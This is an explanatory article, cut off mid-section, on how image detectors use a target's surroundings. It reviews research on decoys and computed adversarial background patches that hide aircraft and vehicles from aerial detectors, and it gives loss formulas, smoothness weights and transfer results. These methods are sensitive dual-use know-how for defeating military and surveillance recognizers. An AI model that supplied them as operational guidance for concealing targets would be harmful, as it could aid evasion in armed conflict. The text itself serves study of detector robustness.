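# Decoys and camouflage that exploit image recognizers' reliance on background

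## How image recognizers use the surroundings of a target

An object detector is a program that draws a box around each object it finds in an image and gives the box a class, such as "truck" or "aircraft", and a score. Satellites, aircraft and drones take far more pictures than people can look through, so companies, scientists and armies use detectors to search the pictures. Investors buy counts of the cars parked outside shops, biologists look for seals on ice, and intelligence staffs search for vehicles and aircraft.

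An army can keep its vehicles from being found by hiding them or by putting out decoys, which are physical imitations made of rubber, wood, paint or scrap. Both practices are much older than computers, but image detectors have an added weakness. The score a detector gives to each box it draws around a possible object depends partly on context, meaning everything in the image other than the object itself, such as ground, tracks, shadows and neighbouring objects. Opinions differ on how far a deceiver can exploit this. Some hold that a computed pattern on the ground can hide a vehicle, while others hold that such patterns rarely work outdoors. A third view, which draws on the war in Ukraine, is that an ordinary decoy in the right place is enough.

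### From pixels to scored boxes

The first version of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, is the easiest to follow. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, resized each picture to 448 by 448 pixels and laid a grid of 7 by 7 cells over it. For every cell a neural network puts out two candidate boxes, 98 in all. Each box has four numbers for its place and size and a fifth for confidence. Training pushes the confidence towards zero where there is no object. Where there is one, training pushes it towards the overlap between the candidate box and the box that a human annotator drew. The cell also gives a probability for each class, on the assumption that some object is there. The program multiplies these together:

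score for a class = P(class | object) × P(object) × overlap

Later work usually calls the confidence the objectness score, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. A box with an objectness of 0.9 and a truck probability of 0.8 scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) as a truck. The program then discards every box that scores below a threshold, and when several boxes cover the same object, it keeps only the highest-scoring one. Raising the threshold, which the user chooses, produces more misses (real targets that go unreported) but fewer false alarms (reports of targets that are not there). Average precision (AP) summarizes accuracy over the whole range of thresholds in one number from 0 to 1, and mAP is the mean of AP over all classes.

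Current detectors keep this scheme but change some details. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 version, which has two output branches. The denser branch covers 8,400 candidate locations, and the default branch returns at most 300 finished boxes. Each location has four numbers for the box and one score per class, but no separate objectness score. YOLOv8 had already dropped the objectness score, according to *A Novel Compression Framework for YOLOv8* (2025). Many experiments on deceiving detectors used older versions and report objectness; the nearest equivalent in a newer detector is the class score.

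### Why pixels outside the box count

The networks in most of these detectors consist of layers, and each unit in a layer takes its input from a small window of the layer below. Units in higher layers therefore depend on larger pieces of the image. The piece that can affect a unit is its receptive field. In YOLO, the receptive fields of the final units span the whole image, as Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) point out in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. But some parts of a receptive field affect the unit much more than others. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) describes this influence as roughly a bell curve that covers only a fraction of the field. Ground beside a vehicle should therefore generally affect the vehicle's detection more than a treeline at the edge of the frame.

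Detectors benefit from using a target's surroundings. An older detector, R-CNN, cut out each candidate region and ran the network on it separately, so it could not use context outside the region, and it was slower and less accurate than later detectors. Redmon and colleagues found that YOLO made less than half as many background errors as Fast R-CNN, a successor to R-CNN that still lacked the larger context. When Saha and colleagues narrowed YOLO's receptive fields, its accuracy on ordinary images fell.

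A wide receptive field lets a network use the context around a target, and training encourages it to do so. The annotator's box marks where a truck is, but not which pixels the network should treat as evidence for it. If most trucks in the training images are on roads, using road pixels reduces the training error, so the network learns to use them. *COBICount* (2026), a paper on counting objects from the air, lists road or parking layouts around vehicles and harbour edges around ships among the likely shortcuts.

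Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how well a network can recognize vehicles from the ground around them, using radar images of ten military vehicle types. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the remaining frame of ground, which was 16 pixels wide. The network named the right type 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could do this because the training and test images in that collection share the same kind of ground. On a second collection, where the test scenes were new to the network, relying on the ground reduced accuracy, which was 22.8% on whole images and 30.8% when the network had only the vehicle to go on. Both tests used small pictures cropped around a single vehicle. Naming that vehicle is easier than finding vehicles in a wide scene, so the figures don't show how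 well a detector would perform.

There is also some direct evidence for aerial detectors. In *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World* (2023), Lian, Wang and colleagues used a method called Grad-CAM to make heat maps of the image regions that influenced several such detectors. The maps highlighted the ground around aircraft as well as the aircraft themselves. However, Saha and colleagues had found Grad-CAM unsuitable for localization unless modified. Experiments that change the background and measure the effect on the detector's score are better evidence.

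### Small targets lean harder on their setting

*Context in object detection* (2025) follows a common convention that a small object fills at most 32 by 32 pixels. Many vehicles are small by this definition when seen from above. In the overhead images that Mundhenk, Konjevod and colleagues (2016) collected for *A Large Contextual Dataset for Classification, Detection and Counting of Cars*, one pixel covers 15 centimetres of ground and a car is 24 to 48 pixels long. At half that resolution, a car is 12 to 24 pixels long. Turrets, wheels and windscreens then merge into a few blocks of colour, and a recognizer has to use the surroundings for evidence it can't get from the object.

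Image recognizers rely more on the surroundings when the target is small. Hu and Ramanan (2016), in *Finding Tiny Faces*, found that giving a detector a view beyond the face improved accuracy by 18.9% for faces of 25 by 20 pixels and by 1.5% for faces ten times as tall and wide. People needed the surroundings of the small faces too. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, greyed out everything except the object and tested how well ten modern networks matched it to others of its kind. The networks kept on average 20% of their normal accuracy for the smallest third of objects and 80% for the largest third. The test measured matching, not detection, but detectors are built on networks of this kind.

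Training can worsen the problem. Jocher and colleagues note that the usual procedure trains only on candidate points inside an object's box. The boxes of the tiniest objects may contain no such points, in which case the network learns nothing from those objects about their own appearance. YOLO26 includes a correction for this.

Among these comparisons of how much of the surroundings to include, only the one by Mundhenk and colleagues used overhead images of vehicles. Their networks classified cars only slightly better as more of the surroundings came into view. They suspected that context matters only in the hardest 1 or 2% of cases, where something covers the car or visibility is poor. Those cases are negligible for a business that counts cars, but an army that hides its vehicles under trees and nets is trying to make every vehicle that hard to recognize.

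### Moving an object to a new background

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) gave the best-known demonstration in *The Elephant in the Room*. They cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at different positions in a picture of a living room. In some positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it reported a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and some books elsewhere in the room, although the elephant did not touch them.

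They then repeated the exercise on 29 images. By a fairly loose criterion, the pasted object disrupted detection of at least one original object in 20.6% of positions. When it covered none of them, the figure was 4.5%, so most of the disruption came from the pasted object blocking others, and only the rest from its effect at a distance. A smaller test isolates the effect of the surroundings better. YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. When everything but the cat was blanked out, the label became "cat". When the area outside the box was filled with random noise and the cat itself was left unchanged, the label became "dog".

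A pasted cut-out has hard edges of a kind that real photographs lack, which makes the image out of distribution (unlike the images the detector trained on). Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that these edges could cause the failure. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) took more care to avoid this problem by blending single objects into new natural backgrounds. They ran five current detectors on the results, and misses rose by between 90% and 227%, depending on the detector. False alarms fell, but this is less informative because the researchers had chosen backgrounds with nothing detectable in them. They also sorted unedited photographs, which have no pasted edges, by how often the object and the type of scene occur together. In the worst-matched fifth, average precision was 23 to 35% lower than in the middle fifth.

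These were everyday photographs taken mostly from the ground, and one drone study suggests weaker reliance on background. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) moved harbour seals from Alaskan ice into offices, deserts and city streets. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of 660 composites, or 6.4%. The miss rate was highest on beaches, at 31.8%, and on some backgrounds the detector also reported seals that were not there. The sample somewhat favours the detector, because it contains only pictures in which the detector had already found seals with a fair score. Still, dependence on context varies between detectors and has to be measured, and this result is a reason not to assume that every aerial detector relies heavily on the scene.

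### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that an aerial image shows an oblong shape with something like a barrel, and that such a shape is 20 times likelier to come from a vehicle than from clutter such as logs, sheds or shadows. How likely is it to be a vehicle? The shape alone cannot settle that. The answer also depends on how common vehicles are in such places, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

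odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

Suppose a vague shape is 20 times as likely to appear when a vehicle is present as when none is. In a prepared firing position, where the prior odds of a vehicle are 1 to 5, the shape raises them to 20 to 5, a probability of 80%. In an empty field, where the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, the same shape raises them to 20 to 1,000, or about 2%. A real vehicle seen more clearly in the field, with evidence of 200 to 1, raises the odds to 200 to 1,000. That is a probability of about 17%, still far below the 80% for the vague shape in the firing position.

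If the threshold is 50%, a recognizer will report a vehicle in the firing position when the object's appearance is 5 times as likely for a vehicle as for something else. In the field, the appearance must be 1,000 times as likely. A crude decoy could therefore be reported as a vehicle in the firing position, while few real vehicles would be recognized in the field.

Using the surroundings this way is rational. If the prior odds are right, four in five such shapes in firing positions are vehicles. But a detector gets its odds from its training images, and those odds don't change when an opponent starts filling firing positions with plywood decoys.

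A neural network can behave as if it carried out this calculation, because training rewards scores that follow how often each kind of object appears in the training images, and those frequencies differ from place to place. It does not do the calculation explicitly and has no separate entry for prior odds.

The resemblance to Bayes' rule is only rough, as two further findings of Zlotnikov and colleagues show. Under Bayes' rule, an object would be easiest to detect in the scene where it is most likely to appear. Their detectors did best when the object fit the scene moderately well and somewhat worse when the fit was closest, perhaps because a very familiar scene brings narrow expectations about light, size and arrangement that a given object may not meet. In the example, the misplaced object keeps its box and gets a low score, so an analyst could recover it by lowering the threshold. The second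 finding is that in the worst-matched scenes, the share of objects with any candidate box fell by 22.5%, while the scores of the surviving boxes fell by only about 3%. Lowering the threshold recovered only some of the lost objects.

### What a deceiver can change

The example has two inputs, the setting and the evidence from the object, and a deceiver can work on either.

One way to exploit context is to place a decoy where real targets are found. The recognizer is more likely to detect a target there, so the decoy needs only a modest resemblance to one. It does need some resemblance, because the setting alone seldom triggers a detection. When Aghakishiyeva and colleagues erased seals from their pictures and filled the gaps with plausible background, the detections disappeared in 36 of 44 images.

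The reverse is to move a real target out of its usual setting, as with the clearly visible vehicle in the field. This also exploits the recognizer's reliance on context, without changing the vehicle.

A deceiver can also leave the target in place and alter the ground around it. One way is to remove tracks or change what stands nearby, which takes away ordinary cues and so shifts the odds in the same way as moving the vehicle. The other is to lay a background patch on the ground beside or around the target. This is a type of adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to change a particular detector's output. It acts through the same wide receptive fields, but it need not resemble anything the detector associates with vehicles or their absence. When Saha and colleagues put a computed patch in the corner of each image, away from every object of the class under attack, mAP fell from 76% to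 55%. A patch of white or random noise did not lower mAP. Both methods exploit context because they change pixels outside the object.

The remaining option is to alter the object with paint, added structures or an on-object patch, which is an adversarial patch on the target itself. The object can stay in a setting typical of the detector's training data, but its appearance then provides weaker evidence of what it is. If disguise cuts the evidence from a clearly visible vehicle from 200 to 1 down to 2 to 1, the vehicle's probability in the firing position drops from about 98% to 29%. This method makes the object look unfamiliar or, with a computed pattern, lowers the detector's score directly, so it does not exploit context.

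A detector can miss a vehicle because of the vehicle's appearance or because of its surroundings, and people often confuse the two because the result looks the same. A paint scheme that defeats a detector is not evidence that the detector uses background. Even careful work can blur the distinction. Zlotnikov and colleagues count rotating an object in place as a change of context, and it raised misses by 93.5% on average. But rotation leaves the background unchanged, and a bus on its side looks strange against any background. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to hold one factor fixed and vary the other. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) left a parked car unaltered and placed patterned strips on the road around it, which lowered the car's objectness score from 0.914 to 0.288.

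### Access and kinds of test

The importance of such a result depends on what the attacker knew. An attacker with white-box access has full access to the detector, including its internal parameters, and can compute a pattern against it directly. Du and colleagues assumed white-box access, arguing that many detectors come from public code, that an attacker may obtain others and take them apart, and that assuming it lets defenders see the worst case. A black-box attacker lacks that access and usually computes the pattern on a substitute detector, hoping it will also work on the target. Lian and colleagues did this with YOLOv5 as the substitute and three other detectors as the targets. Access matters a great deal for computed patterns but much less for decoys or for parking in odd places, which require only a fair guess at what the training images contained.

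The test setting also matters. In a digital test, the experimenter pastes a patch into an image file, so printing, weather and cameras don't alter the pattern before it reaches the detector. A scale-model test includes printing and photography but uses toy-sized targets, like the 18 model aircraft of Lian and colleagues. A full-size test uses real vehicles, which Du and colleagues photographed from a drone at 60 metres and from a tenth-floor balcony at about 40. Full-size tests come closest to use in the field, but they are laborious, so they tend to cover few vehicles and places. The 0.288 above comes from a white-box, full-size test of one car in one side street.

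## The case that patterned ground can hide a target

Du and colleagues lowered a detector's score for a parked car by laying patterned strips around it. Some researchers think a deceiver could take this approach much further. They reason that a detector takes part of its evidence from the ground, and that whoever parks an aircraft usually controls the ground under it. A patch on the aircraft has to fit on the wings or fuselage, which take up few pixels in an overhead image, whereas a patch on the ground can surround the aircraft without altering it. If nearly all detectors rely on context, a pattern computed to fool one of them may also work against others that the deceiver can't access.

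*Universal Physical Adversarial Attack via Background Image* (2022) had already placed objects on a computed background instead of sticking a patch on each one. The main evidence from aerial images is the Contextual Background Attack, which Lian, Wang and colleagues tried against 20 detectors in *CBA* (2023). It grew out of the conference paper for which Lian and colleagues made their heat maps. That paper covered only four detectors.

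### Computing the pattern

The team photographed a model aircraft against a black backdrop and used a program to trace its outline. Within a square picture, only the pixels outside this outline, which make up the background, change.

A computer then varies the square's size, rotation and lighting at random, adds some noise, and pastes the result into aerial photographs, next to the real aircraft in them and in proportion to their size. It runs the detector and collects the objectness scores of all the aircraft found, including the one in the middle of the square. It uses these scores to calculate which small colour change to each background pixel would lower them, then makes those changes and repeats the process.

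Networks learn by the same kind of calculation, but here it changes the picture while the network's parameters stay fixed. The random variation stands in for field conditions. Whoever lays out a pattern can't choose the camera's height or the sun's position, so a pattern that worked at only one angle and brightness would be useless. Over many rounds, changes that help in only a few of the variations tend to cancel out, while those that help in most of them add up.

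The quantity that the computer tries to reduce is called the loss. Here it has two parts:

loss = mean objectness of the detected aircraft + α × roughness of the pattern

If the detector finds three aircraft and scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the first part is their average, 0.7, and lowering it makes the aircraft harder to detect. The second part, usually called total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For each pixel, the computer squares the differences from the pixel below and the pixel to the right, adds the two squares and takes the square root. A pixel of brightness 0.5 with neighbours of 0.8 and 0.1 contributes √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and a pixel in an even area of colour contributes nothing. The weight α, which Lian and colleagues set to 1.5, determines how much smoothness counts relative to hiding power.

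Smoothness matters because a camera blends neighbouring specks of colour, so a finely speckled pattern would not reach the detector intact. In a trial of five smoothness weights from 0 to 150 on the SSD detector, printed patches with little or no smoothing lost much of their effect, while too much smoothing made the pattern too simple to work. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found a similar optimum in a digital test with strips around cars. Their strips reduced objectness by 33% with no smoothness term, by 81% at a weight of 1 and by 47% at a weight of 40. That test involved no printer or camera, so smoothness apparently also helps the computer find a good pattern.

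Woo and Lee's loss has a third term, which the Contextual Background Attack lacks. This is the non-printability score, which penalizes colours that a printer can't reproduce. They also use the highest objectness score in the image where Lian and colleagues use the mean:

loss = highest objectness + 0.01 × non-printability + 2.5 × roughness

Printers do change colours a good deal. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and the copies were on average 46% less colourful. Yet when they restricted a patch for vehicle roofs to colours their printer had produced, it did better against some recognizers and worse against others. The missing term is therefore a weak objection to Lian and colleagues, whose results already include the printer's colour changes because they tested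 real prints.

### Eighteen model aircraft on printed sheets

Lian and colleagues computed a patch using each of the 20 detectors and printed the patches on an office laser printer. They placed 18 model aircraft, at 1:400 scale, on the sheets and photographed them. They then tested whether each detector could find the aircraft on its own patch and on the other 19.

They measured the detector's mean confidence over the 18 aircraft, counting any score below 0.2 as zero. This measure is cruder than average precision and ignores false alarms. In the white-box case, where each patch was tested on the detector it was designed to fool, ten of the 20 detectors found none of the aircraft. The table gives the mean confidence for six detectors, without a patch and with patches from various sources.

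| Detector under test | No patch | Its own patch | Patch from YOLOv5n | Patch from SSD | Patch from YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.306 | 0.861 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.897 | 0.014 | 0.202 | 0.057 | 0.879 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.264 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.677 |
| RetinaNet | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.206 |
| YOLOv5m | 0.904 | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.343 | 0.892 |
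| VarifocalNet | 0.921 | 0.438 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.728 |

The conference version's figures for single aircraft show that these averages conceal quite different outcomes. Swin Transformer averaged 0.022 because it detected one aircraft at 0.40 and missed the other 17. Faster R-CNN averaged 0.264. Its patch hid 11 aircraft completely but did almost nothing for four of the other seven, which the detector still detected at 0.93 or higher.

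In further photographs with different lighting and viewing angles, no aircraft on a patch scored above 0.2. These are strong results for a method that leaves the target unchanged. The team also tried two rival methods, which put patches on the aircraft or beside them. None of those patches hid all 18 aircraft from the detector the team had used to compute it, although a few hid all 18 from YOLOv2, the weakest detector tested.

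### Detectors the patch was not made for

An army will seldom have access to its opponent's detector, so the black-box results, in which a patch is tested on detectors that weren't used to make it, matter more. The patch made with YOLOv5n, the smallest version of YOLOv5, hid every aircraft from seven other detectors. The patch made with SSD worked more evenly across detectors, and mean confidence stayed at or below 0.35 for all 19 others.

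Other patches worked poorly on detectors they were not computed on. With the patch from the FoveaBox detector, YOLOv5x kept a confidence of 0.842, compared with 0.909 on bare ground. The patch from YOLOv2 did worst. It hid all 18 aircraft from YOLOv2 itself but barely affected YOLOv3, and YOLOv5n's confidence was slightly higher with it (0.822) than without it (0.816). Lian and colleagues suggest that YOLOv2 is a poor detector, so a pattern computed on it needs to exploit only a few weaknesses, which better detectors may not share. They may be right, but SSD is about as old as YOLOv2, and its patch was among the best.

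The table's second puzzle is that patches computed on Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5m and VarifocalNet did worse against those same detectors than patches computed on a different detector. For VarifocalNet, the two scores were 0.438 and zero. A patch should do at least as well against the detector it was computed on. The computation may have gone badly on some detectors. Another possibility is that part of the effect has little to do with the particular detector and comes from placing an aircraft on any bold, unfamiliar pattern.

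The black-box test was also easier than a real one would be, because all 20 detectors were trained on DOTA, a public collection of aerial images. Detectors trained on the same images are likely to rely on background in the same ways. An opponent may have trained its detector on images that outsiders have never seen.

One remedy for uneven transfer between detectors is to compute a patch on more than one of them. *Dual Ensemble Enhanced Physical Attacks on Aerial Detection* divides the patch into two segments and computes each on a different detector. In scale-model tests, the combined patches had a stronger effect and transferred better to other detectors.

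### Weak beside the aircraft, strong beneath it

The same patches seemed weak in the digital test. Lian and colleagues treated each detector's results on the clean images as correct, so average precision without a patch was 1. With its own patch, YOLOv3 still reached 0.754 and Swin Transformer 0.604. On the printed sheets, each detector missed 17 of the 18 aircraft. Patches usually become less effective when moved from image files to the real world, so this reversal needs explaining.

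The most likely cause is the position of the patch. In the digital test, as in the computation, the patch lay next to the real aircraft. A picture of the model aircraft took up part of the patch and did nothing to hide the real one. On the printed sheet, a model stood where the picture had been, with the pattern touching it on every side. The pattern was optimized for this arrangement, because the loss includes the score of the aircraft in the middle of the square. The digital test did not measure how well the pattern hid that aircraft.

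Lian and colleagues tried to fit the pattern around the real aircraft during the computation, but the cut-out never matched well because aircraft differ in shape and the camera sees them from different angles. As a result, the pattern covered parts of the aircraft.

Results from the team's earlier method, APPA, support this explanation. When they laid APPA patches beside the model aircraft, Swin Transformer still detected it with a confidence of 0.889 and Faster R-CNN with 0.968. Distance from the target evidently matters a great deal. The change of measure may also explain some of the gap, since an aircraft that scores 0.19 counts as hidden in the printed-sheet test but can still contribute to average precision.

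### Would any busy background have worked?

Standing an aircraft on a printed sheet both removes the ordinary ground and adds a computed pattern. To tell how much the computation contributes, an experimenter needs a control, such as the same aircraft on a plain sheet or on one with random colours. Lian and colleagues report neither for the model aircraft.

As an approximate control, the paper reports that APPA patches printed at the same size and put in the same place under the aircraft barely changed the detector's output. So a patterned sheet of that size is not enough, at least against the detector in that test. The failed patch from YOLOv2 serves as a second, accidental control. It left YOLOv3 and the YOLOv5 detectors almost unaffected, which suggests that strange ground alone has little effect on them. But the same patch cut RetinaNet's confidence from 0.988 to 0.206 and made the RepPoints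 detector miss every aircraft. Perhaps nearly any garish sheet would have worked against those two.

In their follow-up on everyday objects, *Attack Anything* (2024), Lian, Mei and colleagues included the proper control, random noise. They filmed a bottle of cola in front of an LED screen that showed either the noise or a computed pattern. The table gives the percentage of frames in which a detector found the bottle.

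| Detector under test | No pattern | Random noise | Pattern from VarifocalNet | Pattern from YOLOv5n | Pattern from SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 100 | 43.3 | 0 | 91.4 | 98.9 |
| Swin Transformer | 100 | 99.3 | 0 | 93.0 | 92.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 100 | 46.7 | 0 | 57.9 | 100 |
| YOLOv5x | 100 | 85.3 | 3.2 | 59.5 | 99.4 |
| FreeAnchor | 100 | 100 | 21.2 | 95.0 | 100 |

Noise alone hid the bottle from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 more than half the time. Anyone can produce noise without access to a detector, so this result supports the general argument that detectors rely on context. It also suggests that when detection drops on a computed background, the computation probably doesn't explain all of the drop. Still, the pattern computed with VarifocalNet worked far better than noise against every detector in the table, including two that noise hardly affected, so a background computed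 with one detector can also be effective against others.

Patterns made using one detector don't reliably hide a target from another. Faster R-CNN found the bottle about twice as often in front of the pattern from YOLOv5n as in front of plain noise, and even more often in front of the pattern from SSD. Yet in the aircraft test, YOLOv5n and SSD had produced two of the best patches. Someone who couldn't test the patterns on the real detector would have had no good way to choose a substitute.

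*Attack Anything* also reports digital tests that replaced the whole background of ordinary photographs, and noise accounted for much of the drop in detection there too. YOLOv3's mAP fell from 0.661 to 0.574 with noise and to 0.360 with its own pattern. Patterns from other detectors lowered it to between 0.537 and 0.558, only slightly below the result with noise. Patterns transferred better between some other pairs of detectors. RetinaNet's mAP fell from 0.556 to 0.454 with noise, to 0.368 with its own pattern and to 0.362 with the one from Cascade R-CNN, but only to 0.435 with the one from YOLOv3.

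In the clearest comparison with plain ground, the team turned a simulated car through a full circle in 360 frames, first on a uniform grey background and then on a computed pattern. YOLOv3 detected the car in every frame on grey but in none on the pattern. Swin Transformer, YOLOv5l and YOLOv5x still detected it in every frame on the pattern, and Faster R-CNN detected it in 97% of them.

A separate team, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues, covered the full scene of a simulated street with a computed texture in *Adversarial Background*. The share of people whom YOLOv5s detected fell by 43 percentage points, and by 35 points when a program to defend against patches was running. The camera was at street level, so the result supports the general idea more than its use against aerial cameras.

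### The area a full-size aircraft would need

At a scale of 1:400, one centimetre of paper represents four metres of ground. Lian and colleagues describe their patches as about as big as the aircraft. An aircraft 20 metres long would therefore need a square patch of about 400 square metres, roughly one and a half times the area of a tennis court, and an airliner 40 metres long would need 1,600 square metres. The pattern also stays on the ground when the aircraft moves, so it protects only one parking place.

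A smaller pattern would be more practical, but the team's premise was that bigger patches work better. *Physical adversarial background patch against aerial object detection based on Pareto efficiency*, by Li and colleagues (2025), presents a method that, according to Woo and Lee, balances a background patch's effect against its area. A patch is Pareto-efficient if no other patch is better on one count without being worse on the other. Suppose three patches cover 100, 150 and 200 square metres and hide 50%, 45% and 80% of aircraft. The second is not worth considering, because the first is smaller and hides more. The choice between the first and the third depends on how much ground the user can cover. The method finds good compromises, but even a Pareto-efficient patch may be too large to use or too weak to help.

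The backgrounds in *Attack Anything* fill everything around the object. A screen can do that behind a bottle, but hardly anyone could cover an airfield with such a pattern. Du and colleagues, like Woo and Lee, covered far less ground by laying strips around cars.

### What a person would notice

A person who looked at the picture would probably notice the patch at once, because its colours and shapes don't belong on an airfield and they frame the aircraft it is supposed to hide. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), members of the same group, write in *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing Object Detection* that the human eye easily perceives most existing attacks of this kind. Their method adds two terms to the loss, one to keep the pattern's style close to that of the ground nearby and one to keep the pattern similar to the background as a whole. They report that the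 resulting backgrounds work in both digital and physical tests. However, each added term narrows the choice of patterns, which probably makes the backgrounds less effective at hiding targets from the detector.

A garish patch around an aircraft matters less when a detector searches thousands of images and analysts see only the ones it flags, because they may never see an aircraft that the detector misses. If analysts already watch a particular airfield, though, the patch would draw their attention to the aircraft.

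In *Blind object detectors via transferable background adversarial attack*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2027) have since made the broader claim that their findings demonstrate a significant difference in how much background matters to people and to machines. That is plausible for a bottle at close range, which nobody would overlook because of the screen behind it. But the experiments in *Attack Anything*, the earlier version of the paper, tested only machines. The difference may be smaller for very small targets, since Hu and Ramanan found that people also needed the surroundings to recognize tiny faces.

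### Newer detectors

The 20 detectors in the aircraft test all use designs from 2021 or earlier. Evidence on later detectors is thinner, and most of it concerns computed patches in general. In a thesis on hiding from drones, Quaranta (2025) tested previously published patches on newer models and found that they had limited effect, then computed new ones directly on several versions of YOLO, including YOLOv8. *Adversarial Attacks Against AI Powered Object Detection* reports that YOLOv8 is severely vulnerable to patches computed for it. These results suggest that newer detectors can still be attacked but that old patches become less effective, so a deceiver would have to compute a new pattern as the opponent's software changes.

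Shrestha and colleagues tested computed roof patches on simulated vehicles against several detectors, including YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8. Unlike the aircraft test, theirs had a control, an ordinary design of the same size. Of the vehicles that YOLOv8n had found without a patch, it missed 6.3% with the stronger of two computed patches and 3.7% with the ordinary design. More than half of the apparent effect thus came from putting any object of that size on the roof, so a test without such a control could greatly overstate a patch's success. The weak result isn't explained by the researchers having computed the patch on other models, because it gained even less over the ordinary design against RetinaNet, one of the two models they had used (5.3% versus 3.4%). The result doesn't refute the case for patterned ground, because these patches lay on the vehicle and the researchers had limited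 their colours and detail to what a printer and a distant camera could reproduce.

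## The case that printed patterns rarely work in the field

Lian and colleagues tested their patterned ground by placing model aircraft on sheets from an office printer. Sceptics answer that a drone or satellite camera records much less of a printed pattern, and that detail the camera misses can't mislead the detector. Their main evidence is a full-size test by Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), a team mostly from RAND, an American research institute. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, they filmed printed patches from a drone at a property in the Californian desert and found them "entirely ineffective".

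### A Jeep in the desert

The team attacked four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector, all trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. Three had further training on overhead images from satellites (30 centimetres of ground per pixel), aircraft (15 centimetres per pixel) and a low-flying drone that had photographed a military Humvee in the desert.

For each detector, the team computed one patch 160 pixels wide and another 320 pixels wide. Du and colleagues had computed their patches to lower the objectness score of cars, but Hartnett and colleagues used a method that raises the detector's total error through any kind of mistake. Such a patch usually causes false detections on the patch itself, and it may also keep the detector from finding real objects elsewhere in the picture.

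The patches worked in the digital test. The table gives mAP and, after the slash, mean average recall, which is roughly the share of real objects the detector found. It omits the detector that had no further training, which scored close to zero even on clean images.

| Patch in the image | Satellite detector | Aircraft detector | Low-drone detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
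| Random, 160 pixels | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Computed, 160 pixels | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.14 / 0.74 |
| Random, 320 pixels | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Computed, 320 pixels | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

The last column shows that a fall in mAP can be misleading. The larger computed patch reduced the low-drone detector's mAP from 0.71 to 0.02, but recall hardly changed. The detector still drew boxes around the Humvees, but it also drew many where there was nothing. Recall counts low-scoring boxes too, so the boxes around some Humvees may have fallen below a normal threshold. Still, most of the fall in mAP came from false alarms, which do little to hide a vehicle.

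For the physical test, the team printed patches up to 4 feet (1.2 metres) square on several kinds of paper and on fabric. They fixed some to a Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. A drone followed the Jeep and filmed 22 sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team then ran all four detectors on the frames that contained patches and found none in which a patch attracted false alarms or hid anything near it.

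Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that a patch which attracts false alarms is a poor way to hide the vehicle it sits on. They put it on the Jeep to film it against many backgrounds. The failure is more striking because a patch needed only to cause some error, and no patch caused any.

The team also checked for a mistake in their procedure. When they photographed the printed patches up close with a phone, the satellite detector reported many objects on them, but it reported none on a bare white wall. A patch pasted digitally into a picture of the desert site worked too, so neither the printing nor the desert scenery explains the failure. But several patches attached to the Jeep attracted no false alarms in a phone picture, which led the team to suspect scale and lighting.

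### Computed at one size, photographed at another

Scale is the more likely cause. At 0.3 metres per pixel, a patch 160 pixels wide covers 48 metres of ground in the satellite images, but the team printed it 1.2 metres wide, about a fortieth of that width. The drone then filmed it from so high that it filled only a small part of the frame. If the camera had an 84-degree field of view, like the one Shrestha and colleagues simulated, each pixel of the high-definition video would have covered about 11 centimetres of ground from 120 metres up, and the printed patch would have been about 11 pixels wide.

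A much smaller change was enough to stop a patch from working on a satellite image. When Hartnett and colleagues shrank either the patch or the picture around it to 89.5% of its size, the patch had no effect. A 160-pixel patch, for example, would shrink to 143 pixels.

The obvious remedy is to vary the size of the patch during the computation, as Lian and colleagues did. The RAND team did this for only one patch, using sizes from half to double the original, and it worked no better. But that range is far too narrow to cover a reduction from 160 pixels to about 11. The test therefore shows that patches computed at the wrong size fail, but it is weaker evidence about patches computed for the camera's actual height.

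Glare from the sun on the Jeep and dust thrown up by its wheels may have contributed. The detectors were also far from the best available. The satellite detector had an mAP of 0.05 on clean images, while the winner of a competition on the same images reached 0.28. The team judged the drone footage by looking at frames and did not report a success rate for each height or patch.

### How many pixels a one-metre patch covers

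Even a patch of the right size would lose its fine detail at a distance, because each camera pixel records roughly the average colour of the ground it covers. If a pattern consists of black and white squares one centimetre wide and each pixel covers an area 30 centimetres wide, the camera records an even grey and the pattern never reaches the detector.

The arithmetic is simple:

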